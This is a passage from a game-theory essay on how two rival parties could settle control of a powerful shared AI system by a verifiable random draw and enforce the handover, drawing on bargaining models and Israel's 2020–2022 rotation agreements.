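Either party can still stop the draw by attacking while the delay function is running. Until it knows the result, it has no reason to attack, because it expects 0.5 from waiting and 0.4 from fighting. But a party that finishes the calculation early and sees that it has lost may have a reason to attack. A and B could reduce this risk by running the function on the fastest hardware either of them has, and by choosing a shorter delay if they are confident that neither is far ahead.

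A party can also hide how fast its chips can compute the delay function. B might insist on a delay meant to last two hours because it knows it can finish the computation in five minutes. So A should base the delay on the fastest speed it thinks B could have, and treat strong objections to a longer delay as a warning.

### What a checkable draw adds to compliance

With this design, B can know that the toss was fair without trusting A, the witnesses or the beacons. If B chose its own number at random and kept it secret until the others had fixed theirs, the result was random whatever anyone else did. B could still claim that A had stolen its number or broken the hash function, but investigators could look into such a specific allegation.

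This matters most if B cares about fairness. Suppose fighting is worth 0.4 to B, losing a fair toss is worth 0.5, and losing a rigged one is worth nothing. B will then comply only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the toss was fair. At 70%, it expects 0.35 from complying and will fight, while at 95% it expects 0.475 and complies.

A public record also helps B's leaders answer critics on their own side. Investors or officials who want to fight may accuse the leaders of letting A cheat. The leaders can invite these critics to have their own experts check the result, which is easier than asking them to trust a private phone call between two chief executives.

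Outsiders can use the same record to decide whom to punish. Suppose customers, chip suppliers and governments would together impose a loss of 0.5 on B if they were convinced it had broken the agreement. If a disputed draw leaves only a 50% chance of convincing them, B's expected loss is 0.25, which is less than the 0.4 it can expect from a fight. If a clear record raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is 0.45 and B does better by complying.

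The record shows only who won. If a data centre fails during the handover, outsiders can know that B lost the toss without knowing whether B sabotaged the equipment. B can also publicly accept the result while secretly working against A.

A fair draw does not make B any weaker. If B cares only about control and nobody would punish it for fighting, it has the same reason to fight as it did before the draw, even if B is certain that nobody cheated.

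## Renegotiation and defection between the draw and the handover

B now knows that the toss was fair and that it lost. But B still has its own laboratory and its half of the key to the shared system, so A cannot take control without B's cooperation. Until the handover, B can refuse to give up the system, bargain or attack.

### What the loser can still do

B can contest the result without questioning the random number. It might claim, for example, that A hid the system's capabilities when they agreed on the odds. Forethought notes that courts can release a party from a contract because of duress or mistake. Even if B lost the case, it could delay the handover by months.

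B can threaten to erase the weights unless A pays. Erasing them would gain B nothing, so A may not believe the threat. A threat to damage only what would make A stronger, such as the new chips A has bought for the system, is more believable because carrying it out would preserve B's chances in a later fight. If only B's engineers know how to run part of the system, B may not need threats, because it can demand a payment each time A needs their help.

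B can also attack, and has reason to attack before the handover. If the handover raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, B's payoff from fighting falls from 0.4 the day before to 0.08 the day after.

B may want to delay even if it expects to lose in the end. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) studies conflicts in which one side fights to keep what it holds in the meantime. The Tamil Tigers lost Sri Lanka's civil war, but for more than two decades they ran their own territory, with courts and a bank.

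In their model, each side holds a fixed share of the benefits until the dispute ends, and the winner then takes everything. Suppose that B holds 0.9 of the system's benefits during the dispute and A holds 0.1. Resisting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and A has a 90% chance of winning in the end. The permanent settlement each side will accept depends on how much it cares about the time after the dispute.

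| Weight on the time after the dispute | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for both | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 20% for both | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 80% for A, 20% for B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.38 |

In the last row, no fixed division satisfies both sides. A will wait for a prize it expects to win, while B cares mostly about the months in which it still has the system. B might be this impatient if it were running out of money or if its directors expected investors to replace them soon.

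The two sides could avoid the dispute by letting B keep its 0.9 for as long as the dispute would have lasted and then giving A what it is owed. But when the date came, B would rather start a new dispute than hand it over, and A can foresee this. Spaniel and colleagues compare this commitment problem to the one that undermines a coin toss for an indivisible prize.

The model predicts peace if a dispute would end immediately or never end, and conflict only for lengths in between. B would therefore have little reason to stall a handover that took an afternoon, but a handover that B could drag out for a year is more dangerous.

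### The bargain after the draw

If A and B can pay each other, a refusal to accept the toss may lead to a new deal instead of a fight. Suppose that the draw has not changed their strength. Each can still get 0.4 by fighting, and peace saves the 0.2 that a fight would destroy. If they split this surplus equally, each gets

0.4 + 0.2/2 = 0.5

The calculation is the same whether A or B wins, so a non-binding draw has no effect. The parties could have negotiated an equal division without it.

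The draw could still matter if both sides treated the winner as entitled to the whole surplus. A would then get 0.6 and B 0.4, the same as in a lottery with floors of 0.4. B would do no worse by accepting 0.4 than by fighting, but it wouldn't need to accept if it could get 0.5 by holding out.

The bargain changes if the handover makes A stronger. If A then had a 90% chance of winning a fight, A could expect 0.72 from fighting and B 0.08. Splitting the surplus from avoiding that fight evenly gives A 0.82 and B 0.18. B would rather fight before the handover, when fighting is still worth 0.4 to it, unless A gives it at least 0.22 in advance.

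| A's chance of winning after the handover | A's share in later bargaining | B's share in later bargaining | Advance payment B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These payments come from A's other assets. If A pays out of the prize itself, less remains to bargain over later, and the payment in the fourth row rises from 0.22 to about 0.27.

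B has to be able to keep the payment after A takes control of the shared system. Chips delivered to B's data centre do not meet this condition if A could then seize them. Money that B has already paid out to its investors is safer, as is a completed repair to B's software.

A payment large enough to compensate B may still not satisfy the people who run it. Powell models a state with two factions. The faction in power decides whether to fight and must give the other a minimum share of whatever the state gets. If winning a war would help the ruling faction keep power, it may choose war even when the state as a whole would do better under a settlement.

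Suppose that whoever runs B enjoys 80% of what B gets, and their internal rivals enjoy the rest. If B's leaders accept the loss, they have a 50% chance of keeping their jobs. If they fight and win, they have a 90% chance. Fighting is then worth

0.4 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.30

to the leaders, and accepting a settlement *x* is worth 0.5*x*. They will therefore fight unless B gets at least 0.59, though 0.4 would satisfy B as a whole. A can just afford this, since it would concede up to 0.6 to avoid a fight. But if accepting the loss cut the leaders' chance of keeping their jobs to 40%, B would have to get 0.67, and no deal would be possible. It might be cheaper to protect the leaders' jobs than to buy off the whole company.

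### Why promises of later payment are weak

A would prefer to pay B out of what the system earns after the handover. The economist Daron Acemoglu explains why B should doubt a promise of later payment in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). Under the original Coase theorem, private parties who can negotiate and enforce contracts without cost will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever starts with the legal rights. A political version would imply that a ruler and the citizens could always negotiate efficient policies, with the citizens compensating the ruler for any power he gave up.

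Acemoglu argues that the political version of the Coase theorem fails because nobody can enforce a contract against whoever holds power. If the ruler stays, he can break his promises to the citizens. If he steps down in return for a pension, the citizens control the state and can stop the payments. The two sides may therefore be unable to make a deal even when both see that it would benefit them.

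After the handover, A is in the ruler's position. Suppose it has promised B 0.4 of the system's future earnings. B could now expect only 0.08 from a fight, so A can reopen the terms and offer 0.18, and B has no better option than to accept. Even if A made the promise sincerely, B has to consider what A, or A's next chief executive, will want later.

Before the handover, B is in the position of the ruler whom the citizens ask to step down, and it wants its payment first. But if A paid B 0.22 in advance, B could keep the money and fight anyway, for a total of 0.62. A and B could exchange the payment for the system in stages, so that neither ever had to trust the other with much. They could also use a device that binds the winner, if they had built one before the draw.

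*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study of this kind of bargaining, found that groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players had them and even when the group had to redistribute power to use them. A and B might therefore gain from a device that can bind only A, as long as B could not use A's obligations to extort more.

### When both sides want new terms

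Some changes to the agreement would benefit both parties. Suppose A wins everything, but the system's night hours are worth only 0.05 to A. B could use those hours for medical research that it values at 0.25, and in exchange it offers A a dataset worth 0.1 to each of them. A ends up with 1.05 and B with 0.15, compared with 1 and 0 under the original terms.

B could also have got the same hours by threatening to withhold its half of the key. A would have agreed, because 0.95 is much better than a fight, so A's signature doesn't show whether it wanted the change or gave in to a threat. To tell which, an outsider would have to check whether the new terms leave A better off than if B had kept its word, as the trade does, or worse off, as the concession does.

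A ban on all changes would stop the trade along with the extortion. It could also be dangerous. If engineers found a serious flaw in the system after the draw, both sides might want to postpone the handover, but the ban would force them to proceed.

The case for banning renegotiation is stronger once someone has broken the agreement. Suppose that B has posted a bond of 0.4 and resists the handover. If A reports the breach, B forfeits the whole bond to a third party. B could instead pay A 0.2 to keep quiet, which would leave both better off. If B foresees this deal, it expects to lose only 0.2 by resisting, which is too little to deter it.

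A and B cannot enforce a ban on renegotiation by themselves, because they can cancel it whenever they both want to. A third party must hold the bond or the missing part of the key, and must have no reason to accept a change that the rules forbid. The rules could allow trades after the handover and postponements for safety, but forbid waiving a penalty or paying the loser anything new before the handover. B could still demand promises of later payment, but it would know they were worth little.

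Forethought proposes a safeguard for a different problem, where a party accepts a bad deal because it reasoned poorly. The parties could agree that a future AI model may void their deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time. Regretting the outcome would not be enough. A lottery would have to enforce this distinction strictly, because the loser always regrets the outcome and would have every reason to present its regret as an earlier mistake, particularly if the handover had to wait for a ruling. A safer rule would be to hear such claims only before the draw, when neither side knows whether it would benefit from cancelling the deal.

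### Sudden, gradual and guaranteed handovers

A sudden handover leaves B little time to stall, but it also moves all the power at once, so B should attack first unless A has already paid B. The handover would work best if A could take control before B could react, but that is unlikely when the transfer needs B's key, buildings and staff.

A floor does not solve this problem if A provides it later, because A can reduce a floor of 0.4 to 0.18 after the handover.

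A gradual handover can make up for part of the missing payment. Suppose A takes control in eight equal steps, one per period, each of which raises its chance of winning by five percentage points. B keeps full use of the system until the last step and then bargains for 0.18 in every later period. If both sides give each period 0.95 of the weight of the one before, B's average payoff per period is

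(1 − 0.95⁸) × 1 + 0.95⁸ × 0.18 ≈ 0.46

This is more than the 0.4 B could expect from fighting at the start. Seven steps would also be enough, but with six, B's average would fall just below 0.4. A averages about 0.54 over the eight-step schedule, so it also prefers the schedule to a fight.

A would also gain little by reopening the terms along the way, because the schedule already gives B less as B becomes weaker. After four steps, when A's chance of winning is 70%, B could expect an average of 0.33 from the rest of the schedule and 0.34 from bargaining afresh.

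| Handover | B's average payoff from complying | B's fighting payoff at the start | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, with no payment | 0.18 | 0.4 | Fight |
| Sudden, with a floor of 0.4 promised for later | 0.18 | 0.4 | Fight |
| Sudden, with 0.22 paid in advance | 0.4 | 0.4 | Indifferent |
| Eight steps, with B using the system until the last | 0.46 | 0.4 | Comply |

Without a schedule, a gradual transfer may keep the peace but still go badly for B. In the model of repeated concessions that Powell takes from Fearon, the side receiving the concessions always leaves the other indifferent between conceding and fighting, so it takes all the gains from peace.

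Each step also has to change the balance of strength only slightly, which is hard to arrange with an AI system. A can take over staff and computers a few at a time, but the key opens the whole file at once. If the first seven steps barely changed the odds and the last raised A's chance of winning a fight by 40 percentage points, B would have as much reason to attack before the last step as before a sudden handover. To reduce the jump, A could first get access to weaker versions of the system, or the two sides could raise a limit on the system's computing power in stages. Each stage would also give B another chance to stall, so the schedule should not depend on B's approval at every step.

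### Israel's rotation agreement

In 2020, Israel tried to guarantee a transfer of power by law. After three inconclusive elections in a year, the rivals Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz formed a government together. Netanyahu was to be prime minister first, with Gantz replacing him in November 2021. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Rotation Agreement* described the arrangement as two governments, each able to veto the other's decisions.

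The two sides wrote the arrangement into a Basic Law, one of the laws that serve as Israel's constitution. The Knesset's *Basic-Law* (2001), which the Israeli parliament amended for the purpose, anticipated several ways in which a prime minister might avoid handing over:

- The two men would change places automatically on the agreed date, without another vote in parliament.
- The prime minister could not dismiss his partner, who held the title of alternate prime minister, or his partner's ministers.
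- If the prime minister resigned early, the alternate would take over.
- The prime minister needed the alternate's consent to dissolve parliament by order.

But Netanyahu could still avoid the rotation if parliament failed to pass a budget in time. Parliament then dissolves automatically, and in 2020 this led to an election with him still prime minister. The Israel Democracy Institute warned that this gave him a significant incentive not to approve a budget, because he had few other ways left to avoid the rotation. The coalition agreement required parliament to pass the 2020 and 2021 budgets together, and the institute explained that once it did, Gantz was almost sure to become prime minister.

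The parties quarrelled over whether to pass a budget for one year or two. In August they agreed to postpone the deadline by 120 days, and parliament approved the change two hours before the original deadline, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Delays Budget Deadline, Avoiding Another Snap Election* (2020). Both sides wanted the delay, which saved the government for a while but left the gap in place. Gantz would face the same problem again in December, with less of the waiting period left.

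Axios' *Israel's government collapses, with yet another election due in March* (2020) reported that in the December negotiations, held under the threat of an election, Gantz demanded a 2021 budget and a legal guarantee of the rotation. A bill would have postponed the deadline again by about a week and given the parties until 5 January to pass the 2021 budget, but a few members of parliament defeated it, according to the Times of Israel's *Handful of rebel MKs surprise Netanyahu, Gantz with no votes*. Parliament dissolved at midnight on 22 December, seven months after the government took office. Netanyahu stayed in office until the election, and Gantz never became prime minister.

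Netanyahu may not have planned this outcome. Hoffman (2020), in *Netanyahu-Gantz gov't fails, Israel heads to polls*, reports that the parties had agreed to an extension before Gantz made new demands, and that rebels from both parties voted the extension down. Netanyahu said he had not wanted an election. But he had less to lose than Gantz from a failed negotiation, because the law left him in office. No one had to break the law to prevent the handover, because parliament only had to fail to pass a budget.

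The next government, in which Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid also agreed to take turns as prime minister, closed the gap. In July 2021 parliament amended the Basic Law by 61 votes to 2, The Jewish Press (2021) reported. The alternate would now become prime minister immediately if parliament missed the budget deadline, or if it voted to dissolve itself with the support of at least two members from the prime minister's side. When parliament dissolved itself in June 2022, Lapid took over the next day, although he led only a caretaker government until the end of the year.

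The amendment closed the gap but also reversed the incentive, so an alternate who wanted to take office early could now gain from a missed budget. The dissolution clause guards against this by requiring votes from the prime minister's side, but the budget clause has no such condition.

A and B would face the same difficulty. Suppose their agreement requires both sides to sign a safety certificate before the handover. If B keeps the system until they sign, B can delay the handover by asking for more tests. If A takes control automatically after a month without a certificate, A has reason to obstruct the tests. The agreement could instead refer the decision to an outside examiner after a month and shut the system down for both sides until the examiner ruled. Neither side could then gain use of the system by causing a delay, though B might still prefer a shutdown to a handover. The parties would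 have to work out who would benefit if any other step failed, and rivals with powerful AI might find gaps that the drafters had missed.

The Israeli agreement was a rotation whose order both men knew from the start, so Gantz accepted the second turn without losing a draw. His position was closest to that of a loser who lets the winner take control in return for a promised share later. The case therefore gives a reason to doubt promises from whoever takes control first, but it is weak evidence about whether a party would stand down after losing a draw. The agreement was also made in a country with working courts and a single army, whereas rival states with powerful AI would share neither.
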